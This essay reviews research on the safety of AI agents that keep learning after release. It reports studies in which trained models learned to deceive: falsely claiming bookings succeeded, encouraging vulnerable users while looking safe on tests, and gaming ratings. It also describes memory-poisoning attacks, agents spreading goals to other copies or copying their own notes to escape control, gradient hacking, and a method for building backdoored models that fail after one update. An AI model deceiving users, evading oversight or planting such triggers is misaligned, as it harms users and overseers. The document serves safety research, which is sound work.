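| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

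El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After training, the model praised the case's soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

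Many of the increases are small. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's misleading pitches rose only from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. The abstract also pairs that rise with a sales gain from a different training run, whereas the table lists each gain with the harm from the same run. The largest increase is much harder to dismiss, because Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate as they became more popular. Competition for attention evidently doesn't always reward falsehood, and a developer might not know in advance which jobs will reward it.

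In the one case that El and Zou checked with real people, the participants also preferred the trained model's work, choosing the trained Llama's pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A company that tracked only its sales would see an improvement and have reason to continue the training.

### Learning which users to mislead

El and Zou trained each model once. In the earlier *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly let a model talk to simulated users and then retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used small models that are now well out of date, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, though the same problems appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model.

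In one setting, users asked the model to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the model for encouragement. The original model had almost always responded responsibly, but the retrained one encouraged the users.

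Some real users probably wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second test with only 2% of users responding well to it. Short descriptions of the users contained clues to traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The model learned to use these clues, encouraging the vulnerable 2% and giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

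An agent that works with the same person for months would know far more about them than a short description could tell it. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate add-on to the model's weights. Separate add-ons keep a fault from spreading to other users, but they could fit the agent more closely to one user's weaknesses.

Besides misleading users, an agent could earn undeserved ratings by altering the software that records them, if it has access. Researchers call this wireheading. The Aether researchers regard it as less central to on-the-job learning because a model could also do it during ordinary training. But they think continued learning makes it more likely that an agent will be given control of its own reward or learn enough to take it.

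The Aether researchers suggest that tasks lasting weeks could favour agents that plan towards distant outcomes and treat everything else as a means to them. Williams and colleagues looked for a similar effect in conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than it did in conversations of one or two steps. The idea is plausible, but their experiment doesn't support it and is at most weak evidence against it.

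### Narrow training with broad effects

A bad incentive in one job may also affect how an agent behaves in others. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in areas the examples didn't cover. El and Zou use the term more loosely, for harmful by-products of training, and they looked for harm only in the tasks they had trained models on. They also review earlier work on the stricter kind. Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow, unsafe datasets, and the models began to give harmful or deceptive answers on other subjects. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible.

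These experiments began with bad data, whereas a job may supply good data with a few bad incentives. Williams and colleagues studied a case closer to this. Harmful behaviour their models learned on some topics consistently carried over to related topics, and often to quite different kinds of task. But when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the model confined its bad advice to those users. The developer can't tell from the job alone whether a fault will spread widely or stay hidden in a small group of conversations, so they would need to look for both.

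### Correcting an agent as it learns

One way to limit unwanted changes in an agent's behaviour and goals is character training, which teaches a model stable values and ways of behaving. The Aether researchers are cautiously optimistic that it will improve until later training can no longer easily override it. Developers could also give the agent a little more character training each day before its updated version goes into service.

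Williams and colleagues tried a version of this by adding two standard collections of safety examples to every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, so the extra training could have made the fault harder to find. The experiment doesn't show that repeated character training would fail, since the model was small and the examples were general. Examples that targeted the fault might have worked better, but the developer would have had to know about the fault first.

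Another model then screened conversations for harm before training, which worked better but not reliably. In the booking task, screening stopped the model being trained from falsely reporting success, but that model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This also earned good ratings, and the screening model had trouble recognising it as harmful.

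On-the-job learning could also make faults quicker to fix. A developer who discovers a fault now often adds a line to the agent's instructions. If the agent can learn during use, the developer could instead retrain it on the situation that went wrong. The Aether researchers think this could be more robust, but they are unsure whether a method that teaches skills well will teach values equally well. Somebody also has to notice the fault first, which is difficult if the agent behaves well with 98% of its users.

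### How much harm fits inside a limit?

A bound on updates does not change the job's incentives. It limits how much the agent can change in response to them, but even the earlier example's limit of 0.02 nats from the tested checkpoint may be too loose.

Qwen's rate of false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The minimum KL divergence for a change of that size is slightly less than 0.02 nats per post, so the limit wouldn't rule out even the largest increase in the table. It might well have stopped this training run, because the training presumably changed Qwen's style too, and those changes also count towards the total divergence. But an agent that changed little except its accuracy could have produced just as many false posts without breaching the limit.

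Harm to a small group can be even easier to miss. Suppose that the tested agent gives dangerous encouragement in 1% of conversations, and that 2% of users are vulnerable. If the company limits the average divergence over all users to 0.02 nats, the agent can use the whole allowance on the vulnerable ones. It then has 1 nat for each of their conversations, enough to raise their rate of dangerous encouragement from 1% to about 36%, while the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.7%. If the company instead applied the limit to each user's conversations separately, the rate for vulnerable users could reach no more than 3.6%.

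Tightening the limit has drawbacks. El and Zou's review cites Kaczér and colleagues, who found that penalising KL divergence reduces emergent misalignment but makes models perform worse. A tight limit may also make it harder to correct faults that the tested checkpoint already had.

### When an agent reflects on its goals

An agent might also change through its own reasoning, without anyone rewarding the change. Suppose a customer-service agent has learned to be honest and to keep customers calm. A worried customer asks whether her order will arrive by Friday, and it probably won't. The agent could handle such conflicts case by case, as people often do. Or it could reason that honesty matters because it is usually good for customers, and therefore that a comforting falsehood is acceptable whenever it does more good. This principle fits nearly all of the agent's past behaviour, but it also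 permits lies the agent would previously have avoided.

Richard Ngo describes this kind of change in *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His main human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and give up some of those intuitions.

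According to Ngo, an agent gains simplicity by replacing many values with one, but it may also be conservative, tending to preserve the values it already has. Depending on the balance between these tendencies, the same starting point could lead to very different results. An agent that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might come to value general benevolence, while one that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value gaining power over the world. In either case, the agent's ordinary behaviour might look acceptable before the change, which makes the result hard to predict.

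The Aether researchers expect such reflection when an agent's values conflict, when its instructions don't settle what people would want in a new situation, or when a discovery about the world undermines the terms in which it understood its goals. They give the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An agent that values conscious welfare might similarly have to rethink that goal if it came to doubt that consciousness exists.

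Developers may even encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, expresses the hope that Claude will examine those values and find that it endorses them, seemingly because values hold up better in new situations after an agent has thought them through. That could be right, and some changes in values would be improvements, such as extending moral concern to animals.

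An agent that learns on the job can keep its conclusions after a session ends, so the next session can start from them and extend them. An agent might also reason in a particular way because it expects training to make the resulting conclusion permanent, which is a form of gradient hacking.

### Will reflection change goals?

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. To do a job well, an agent has to think about how to achieve its goal, but it doesn't obviously have to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. The Aether researchers reply that a complex job requires an agent to question its subgoals, and that the same habit could extend to its main goals. Developers might also succeed in building agents that don't question their instructions.

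Reflection might also leave the agent's values mostly unchanged. People feel little need to find one principle behind their tastes in food, and Ngo suspects that AI systems will systematize their values less than people do, because large neural networks have less need to save space. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which an agent's values become narrower. An agent with a broad aim of acquiring resources might come to care only about money if money were the only resource it ever handled. This narrowing could remove a dangerous goal that rarely affected the agent's behaviour.

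There is little direct evidence. When Ngo wrote, he knew of no AI system that had systematized even its beliefs in the high-level way that scientists do. The closest parallel he offered was grokking, in which a neural network that seems to have finished learning suddenly gets much better at new examples after further training. Researchers often explain grokking as the network replacing a complicated solution with a simpler one, but this explanation is about how networks solve problems and provides little evidence about what goals they pursue.

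When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This written reasoning may not reveal what actually produced the advice. If it does, the reward had shaped the model's reasons, whereas Ngo's process requires reasons to shape later behaviour. That could happen if an agent saved its excuses as lessons and turned an excuse for misleading one user into a general policy of deceiving people for their own good. The experiment didn't test this, because the training didn't include the written reasoning.

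The Aether researchers also surveyed AI safety researchers while writing their sequence. Ten people replied, one of whom asked for their answers to be left out of the results. The other nine included staff at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, university researchers and four people who stayed anonymous. Eight of the nine expected learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of the seven who answered a further question expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents, meaning the first agents that could do the work of most full-time jobs or earn most of the world's wages.

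The two answers are compatible, since an agent can examine its goals and keep them. One respondent expected reflection mainly where an agent's tendencies conflict or its goals don't cover a new situation, and saw less reason for an agent with a single clear goal to abandon it. The sample is too small to establish what people in the field think. The organisers called the survey fairly low-effort, every question was optional, and the respondents had read an earlier version of the arguments. The survey does show that people who have thought about the subject disagree about the most important step.

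Character training might help here by giving the agent values firm enough to hold when it questions them. It would also help if agents reasoned and recorded what they learned in plain language, because a monitor could then look for worrying conclusions before the agents acted on them.

A limit on how far the weights can move would be a poor safeguard against this kind of change. Ngo points out that systematization could leave most of an agent's goals in place while changing how they relate to one another. An agent that valued honesty for its own sake might come to value it only as a means to some other goal. Its weights might move very little, and its behaviour might stay the same in every ordinary task and differ only when honesty no longer served that goal.

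A limit on behaviour has the same difficulty if the developer measures drift only on familiar tasks. The running comparison with a checkpoint proposed in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* would do better, because it covers each new situation as it arises. But nobody has tested how the checkpoint behaves in that situation. If the checkpoint reads the same saved notes as the agent, the notes might change its behaviour too, and the comparison would show little difference between the two.

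Even an agent with frozen weights can question its goals during a long session, so bounds on learning don't prevent reflection. Regular resets that also cleared the agent's notes would stop its conclusions from building on one another.

### When goals pass between copies

Popular agents run as many copies at once, and copies that share what they learn can also share changes in their goals. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, gives the example of an agent that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. This usually has trivial effects, but occasionally the agent leaves a note in a shared memory that people can't read, urging later copies to care more about the welfare of AI systems. Copies that read the note add others, and the concern grows until it is strong enough to motivate the agent to take power over the developer,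 for example by secretly tampering with the data used to train the next model.

Mallen's central claim is that some goals spread better than others. One copy might acquire the goal of finishing today's task quickly, while another acquires the goal of influencing the company over the coming years. Only the second copy's goal gives it a reason to change what other copies do next month. Such goals should therefore appear unusually often in what copies pass on, even if they start out rare. Mallen also argues that many long-term, influence-seeking goals are dangerous, so the goals that spread best could be among those developers most need to avoid.

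A goal spreads if each copy of the agent that has it leads, on average, more than one copy in the next round to adopt it. Suppose 100 copies have the goal. If the average is 1.2, about 620 copies will have it after ten rounds. If the average is 0.8, only about 11 will. Mallen's argument gives a reason to expect a higher average for influence-seeking goals, but it doesn't establish that the average would be above 1.

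Some ways of sharing lessons also make it easier than others for copies of an agent to pass information to each other. They can do this directly through a shared memory bank, codebase or workplace chat. Training their shared weights on documents and conversations from their work could provide another route. Training on rewards alone is a less obvious route, since people decide which behaviour to strengthen. A copy would have to choose its actions with that training in mind, and even then it might not be able to pass on anything very specific.

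Mallen calls the risk speculative and wrote that there were no clear examples of it. In the nearest case, people acted as go-betweens. The Aether researchers cite Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopt in long conversations. The chatbots persuaded users to bring up the same character in other chats, share prompts that recreate it and post descriptions of it online. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread between copies without shared memory, but not that the copies shared a long-term goal or that direct sharing would produce one.

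There is also a good argument that dangerous goals would not persist. A note that helps with today's task is useful within hours, while a note that serves a plan for next year may bring no benefit for months. If the system keeps whatever is useful soonest, it will tend to drop the notes that serve long-term plans. Choosing among notes also shapes behaviour less strongly than the intensive training a model goes through before release, so if that training didn't produce a power-seeking agent, a collection of notes may be unlikely to. On this view, developers should worry first about the spread of bad habits they have already seen, such as careless work and cheating on tests.

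However, a real project continues and later copies of the agent will inherit it, whereas a training exercise usually has no consequences after it ends. An agent trying to make progress on a real project therefore has a practical reason to influence those copies, even if it began with no interest in power. For instance, it might hide its disagreement with a planned update so that later copies would carry on its approach. Which consideration is stronger may depend on the form future memories take. Mallen expects research on the problem to become more productive once agents get better at using long-term memory.

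The three kinds of change could also build on one another. An agent might pick up a bad tendency from its job, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and pass the principle to other copies of itself. Interrupting any of these steps would reduce the danger from the rest.

Developers have some advantages here. They can use the original agent, which presumably doesn't share the new goal, to search the shared memory for signs of trouble. They can also run a monitor with no access to that memory, so that a persuasive note can't influence it, although the monitor may then lack the background to recognise a bad action. A developer who finds the problem early can also use shared updates to correct every copy at once.

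A bound on each copy's drift limits how much that copy can change, whatever it reads from the others, but not how many copies change in the same direction. If a thousand copies each stay within their bound but all shift towards the same goal, their small changes could add up in a way that independent errors wouldn't. A company that sets a separate bound for each copy therefore also needs to check for patterns across copies.

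Mallen's other proposals limit the reach of updates instead. Developers can divide the agents among several separate memory banks, run some copies without long-term memory, or regularly delete memories and restore earlier weights. The drawback is that agents learn less from one another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned through their weights needed an average of 15.0 sessions to satisfy users when each learned alone, and 10.3 when a single model learned from all three users. Sharing made little difference for two systems that stored lessons in memory, reducing their averages from 15.1 sessions to 14.5 and 14.9. If this result holds outside a small simulation, keeping agents' memories separate would slow their learning only slightly, while companies that retrain weights would have a much stronger reason to let one model learn from all users.

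## Is an agent safe if it learns only by writing notes?

The coding agent in the earlier example could keep learning for months by saving notes, without any change to its weights. In many such agents, a search picks out the saved notes that seem relevant to each new task and places them in the context window beside the user's request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

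y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the request, M(x) is the set of retrieved notes, π is the model and y is its response. The model π stays the same, so everything the agent learns has to reach its behaviour through M(x).

Some notes record facts or advice, and others are skills, which are saved procedures for recurring jobs. According to *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, adds to its memories and skills but does not change the code that runs it.

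### The case for notes

The Aether researchers would like future learning agents to work much like Claude Code. Such an agent saves its lessons in plain language, must take a visible action to do so, and reasons in writing when it uses them. People can filter notes before the agent saves them and read, correct or delete them afterwards. Learning through notes also leaves the tested checkpoint unchanged.

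A developer can delete one bad note and keep the rest, but bad lessons in the weights are much harder to isolate, and rolling back the weights discards the good lessons too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a 2026 experiment that mixed flawed medical answers into otherwise clean training data. Even when the flawed answers made up only 1% of the data, one large model's dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points on a test of honesty under pressure. To undo this, a developer would have to find the flawed answers and retrain the model without them.

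The Aether researchers also think that an early choice to have agents learn through notes could last. Once companies build their software around readable notes and engineers use them to trace faults, companies need a larger gain from learning in the weights to justify switching. The researchers still expect weights to store some knowledge more efficiently. How well an agent can work from notes alone is a separate question.

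### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Freezing an agent's weights doesn't bound its behaviour if it can keep adding notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changed as agents learned through their weights, notes, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps for handling a task). To test notes, they had a coding agent go through a collection of real software faults three times and save strategies for fixing them. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the notes came from ordinary bug fixing.

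If those refusal rates are accurate, the KL divergence between the agent with notes and the agent without them is at least 1.6 nats per malicious request, using the earlier two-outcome calculation. That is about 80 times the 0.02-nat limit in the earlier example. A company that averaged the divergence over all tasks might still miss the change if fewer than about one request in 80 was malicious.

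The table shows some of the results for each way of learning.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Refusal of malicious coding requests, model with 7 billion weights | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Unsafe actions completed by an agent that operates a computer | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Notes | Refusal of malicious coding requests, model with 480 billion weights | 99.4% | 54.4% |
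| Tools | Unsafe handling of a task after making a tool for a similar one, average of eight models | Not measured | 65.5% |
| Workflow | Refusal of malicious coding requests, model with 72 billion weights | 36.3% | 5.6% |

These figures don't support ranking the four by danger, because the models differed greatly in size and initial safety. The tool test also didn't include agents that had made no tool, and they might have handled the second task just as badly. But the table shows large losses of safety in agents whose weights never changed. In the workflow test, the system had learned to make three attempts at each task and choose among them. It sometimes preferred the most detailed attempt, which could be the most harmful one if the request was malicious.

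Harm through notes can also arrive suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent's safety every ten rounds. Safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Safety declined gradually in the models that retrained their own weights, but this contrast rests on little data, since each check of the customer-service agent used only ten queries. If the contrast holds, a monthly review could come too late for an agent that keeps notes, although a single bad lesson should be easier to find and remove than a gradual change in the weights.

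In a further test, Shao and colleagues wrote the agents' past experiences themselves, so that copying whatever had earned good feedback would hurt the user or the business. One medical agent, whose notes recorded success with reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models, including GPT-5, made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without notes. Telling the models to treat notes as references and not as rules reduced the average to 51.4%. These percentages measure how easily bad notes mislead a model, not how often an agent would write such notes.

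### Harmless notes can make an agent less safe

Notes can make an agent less safe even when they come only from harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave agents such notes and ran seven models on three safety tests, two involving websites and one involving a household robot. Every model became less safe on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of harmful browser tasks without notes and 22% when it kept adding notes as it worked. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the figure went back to 17%, so the increase came from the content of the notes and not from extra text distracting the model from its safety training. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents even less safe.

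Notes from successful tasks mostly describe how to get something done and rarely when to stop. A robot's note on lighting a stove can help it make dinner, but also start a fire if someone asks it to.

Part of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in competence. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In about 39% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, the agent had been unable to complete the harmful task, and the test had counted that as safe.

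When the agents also saved notes about refusals, the harm was reduced, but they refused more harmless requests. A company has to test how the agent behaves with its notes loaded, because even a filter that removed every alarming note would have let through the notes that weakened safety here.

### Notes that outsiders can corrupt

As they work, agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some of this material can end up in their notes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Both sessions can look normal. Chu also cites an attack in which people with no special access planted false memories 98.2% of the time.

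Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over many sessions. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem over three rounds, giving nine models a mix of accurate and misleading notes. On questions about subjects such as health and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27% of the time without notes and 67% with them. When simulated users also rewarded risky shortcuts, the rate reached 80% by the third round.

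General safety instructions reduced the average rate of unsafe answers in the first round from 76% to 56%. Giving the models web search and a tool for correcting their notes worked better, reducing Gemini's rate to 19%. Xie and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agents used tools such as email. Two models did about as badly on those tasks without notes as with them, so their failures there are weak evidence that notes are dangerous.

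Corrupted notes have also caused unsafe behavior in agents that people already use. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several methods of saving skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard setup. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out that person's files, though it would have handled the same request safely without the skill.

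All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. These results show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and Mao and colleagues built them around patterns already known to cause trouble. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the figures don't describe how Claude Code or Codex perform with their makers' own models.

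Mao and colleagues then added checks to OpenClaw. One removed unsafe steps from a skill before the agent saved it, and another favoured less risky skills when the agent searched for one. In the new session, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed less of its legitimate work because some repairs removed steps it needed. A second version tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them, which avoided most of this loss and still reduced harm by 16 percentage points.

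In both the refund and the settings-file examples, the agent turned a single event into a general rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that the safety problem starts with this kind of promotion, when a stored experience gains authority or applies more widely than before. A filter that looks only for malicious wording could miss the change from an accurate record ("The customer was happy with the refund") to a bad policy ("offer refunds to keep customers happy").

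Bad notes can also become harder to recognise over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that acts on a corrupted note writes further notes consistent with it, so the original no longer stands out. An agent that merges notes to save space may also drop a safety warning, and the remaining notes won't show that it existed. Developers therefore need to keep old versions of the notes.

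### Copying an agent as a file

Notes may be worse than learning in the weights in one respect, since they could be easier to steal. A leading model's weights are very large files that its developer has strong reasons to guard, while a year of notes might take up a couple of megabytes. Anyone who copies the notes and has access to the same model can run an agent with the same lessons without stealing any weights.

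Storing an agent's notes separately from its software is often convenient. Cai and colleagues' system keeps an agent's memory, settings and login credentials in separate storage, so they remain available when a new version replaces the agent's software. But an agent that can run commands and rent a server might also copy its own notes elsewhere. Security systems designed to detect the theft of weights could easily miss such a small file, and deleting the original notes wouldn't delete the copy.

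The copy still needs a model to run on. If it depends on a company's service, that company can cut it off. Moving to another model would avoid this, but the new model may respond differently to the same text.

Researchers have tested how well a chatbot's persona survives such a move. They first trained GPT-4o to favour a persona like the "spiral personas" described earlier, which had spread when users shared prompts. In this persona, the trained model discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve. The two models used the resulting plan to produce 50 conversations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them.

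Afterwards, the new model rated seven possible identities from −2 to 2, without seeing the persona's prompt. It rated the persona 1.38 points above the average of the other six, whereas GPT-4o without this training had rated it 1.08 points below. Training Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company, on the same conversations raised the difference only from 0.25 to 0.42.

The researchers also showed the original persona pairs of answers and asked which was its own. When both models had the prompt, it was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, little better than guessing. When the new GPT-4o didn't have the prompt, the persona was right 98% of the time. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the prompt, which anyone can copy. However, the persona was a poor judge, since it also mistook an untrained GPT-4o with the prompt for itself in 78% of pairs.

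The researchers set up every stage of the experiment and supplied access to the training services, so it doesn't show that an agent can copy itself unaided. It also tested a persona's style and sense of identity, not skills learned on a job. But the copy could be made without possessing GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI suppressed the original personas by training models against them, rerouting some conversations and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat product. Each step relied on the company's control of the model.

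### What makes notes legible in practice

Storage format is the easiest condition to check. A skill that contains program code is easier to read than an opaque list of numbers but harder than plain language, since the people responsible for the agent may not be programmers. Storing each lesson separately also helps, because a reviewer can then remove one without disturbing the others.

Retrieval is harder to check because many systems search by numerical similarity, so a reviewer can't tell from a note's wording which future requests will retrieve it. Developers can record which notes the agent retrieved for each response. Mao and colleagues kept separate records of what their agents saved, what they retrieved and whether harm followed, which showed where each failure began.

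Safety also depends on the number of notes. An agent that saves twenty 50-word notes a day will have 7,300 after a year, which one person could read in about 24 hours. But if the agent retrieves three at a time, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did, those notes can form about 65 billion different sets. A reviewer who has read every note still won't know how most combinations will affect the agent. Cai and colleagues argue that a model also follows any one piece of guidance less reliably as notes accumulate. A note that warns the agent to be careful would then have less effect, while many notes about finishing tasks could still lead the agent to act.

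Finally, it helps if the agent states which notes it used, although this statement, like other written reasoning, may be wrong. A reviewer can check it by rerunning the request in a test environment with a note removed. Three retrieved notes give only eight combinations to try, though each may need several runs because a model's responses vary.

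## Can a safety test still vouch for an agent that keeps changing?

An agent can drift from its tested checkpoint through changes to its notes as well as its weights. A company that lets its agent learn therefore has to decide how long to rely on its pre-release tests and what to do after that.

### What a test certifies

Suppose the company in the earlier example gives its agent 3,000 test tasks, and the agent deletes files without permission in three of them. That is a rate of 0.1%, although with so few deletions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The result applies to customers' files only if the agent still behaves as it did in the test, and each update makes that less certain. A larger test of three million tasks would measure the checkpoint's deletion rate almost exactly, but it wouldn't show whether the agent that customers are using six months later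 still deletes files at that rate.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known security holes. By month six, neither finding is reliable. Security researchers' legitimate questions have taught CodeBot more about attacking software. Other users objected when it refused their requests, most of which were reasonable, so training rewarded it for giving way and it now refuses less often. It may also have learned to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. If so, repeating the original test would make CodeBot look safer than it is.

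The initiative describes such a test as having a half-life, a helpful comparison that may suggest a steadier decline than the evidence supports. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the customer-service agent's safety was stable for 60 rounds and then collapsed, so a company can't simply calculate an expiry date for its test.

### Models that fail after one harmless update

CodeBot's decline takes months. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) examined how much a single update could change a model, focusing on black-box tests, which use only the model's answers, not its weights.

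Their argument starts with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model with weights θ is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. One step of training on a dataset V then changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L is the model's error on V, the gradient ∇L is the direction that would increase this error fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The model is robustly aligned for V if it still gives no forbidden answer after the step, whatever the value of α.

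Bakman and colleagues prove that a statically aligned model can fail to be robustly aligned. This holds for any choice of O and V that meets mild technical conditions, even if V is a single maths problem with its correct answer. They also prove that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, however many questions the testers ask.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, suppose two networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 100 and 0.01. They give the same output for every input, so no question can distinguish them. Both then take one training step on an input of 1 whose correct output is 1.1, with a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as L. The first network's output rises from 1 to about 1.002, while the second's rises from 1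 to 11, because its large weight magnifies both the change to the small weight and the effect of that change.

In the full proof, the single weights become matrices. Bakman and colleagues express a network's last layer as two matrices, W₁ and W₂, and replace them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. The matrix A and its inverse cancel out whenever the network answers a question, but they change the gradient. A designer can choose A so that one training step makes the network give any particular forbidden answer. A larger hidden layer gives the designer more numbers to choose, so the number of forbidden answers the designer can hide may grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters, with no upper limit.

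Bakman and colleagues then trained a similar flaw into two real language models instead of using the construction in the proof. The training rewarded both safe answers from the model's current weights and harmful answers from the weights it would have after one more training step. That step used 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of harmless general instructions. The table shows how often the ordinary and doctored models gave safe answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that were not included in the training.

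| Data used for the one update | Ordinary Llama | Doctored Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Doctored Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction collection | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

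Before any update, the doctored Mistral scored as safer on this test than the ordinary one, so a customer comparing their scores would have picked the wrong model. The same method hid other faults. After one step on the original examples, a doctored Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had begun to answer dishonestly. Another revealed all the private facts it had seemed to forget.

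These results show that such models are possible, but Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces them. The ordinary Llama hardly changed after any of the updates. The method stopped working when the researchers designed models for a step ten times smaller. Because the doctored models didn't use the exact construction in the proof, a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder could add any published benchmark to the training. Keeping the test questions secret may not help much either, since the models passed tests they had never seen.

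The evidence on scale is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. To measure how much a model could hide, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama to memorise random strings that would appear only after an update, using LoRA adapters of ranks 2 to 16. The number of strings it could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank. This fits the prediction that a model can hide more when it has more trainable parameters, but every run used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment did not compare small models with large ones.

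For a company that trains its own agent and has no reason to sabotage it, the slow loss of refusals that Bach and colleagues measured is a more likely danger than a hidden trigger. A company that builds on someone else's model has more reason to worry about a trigger. Either company could run trial updates before release and test the results, which avoids the limitation in the theorem because testers would not rely on the original model's answers alone. But the trial updates have to resemble the real ones, since a tester who tried a single update step on maths problems would have found little wrong with the doctored Llama.

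### Testing the path an agent might take

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes centring safety testing on trial learning. It distinguishes three levels of learning, which an agent can combine: CL1 happens only in the context window, CL2 adds a lasting store such as notes or skills, and CL3 changes the agent's weights or architecture.

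Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an agent at any moment by its behavioural profile, meaning its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). As the agent learns, its profile changes along a trajectory. An ordinary safety test measures one point on that trajectory. They want evaluators to find out which profiles an agent could develop, and to forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

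To explore the possibilities, evaluators would build sandboxes, closed test environments in which an agent goes through many sessions of simulated work. They might put a hundred copies of CodeBot through six months of simulated work. Some copies would help simulated security researchers, others would face users who complained about refusals, and a few could choose their own tasks. Every so often, the evaluators would switch off learning and give each copy the usual safety tests. If all hundred copies stayed safe, the evaluators could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such trajectories go wrong. But if a million users each had their own copy, 3% would be 30,000 unsafe agents.

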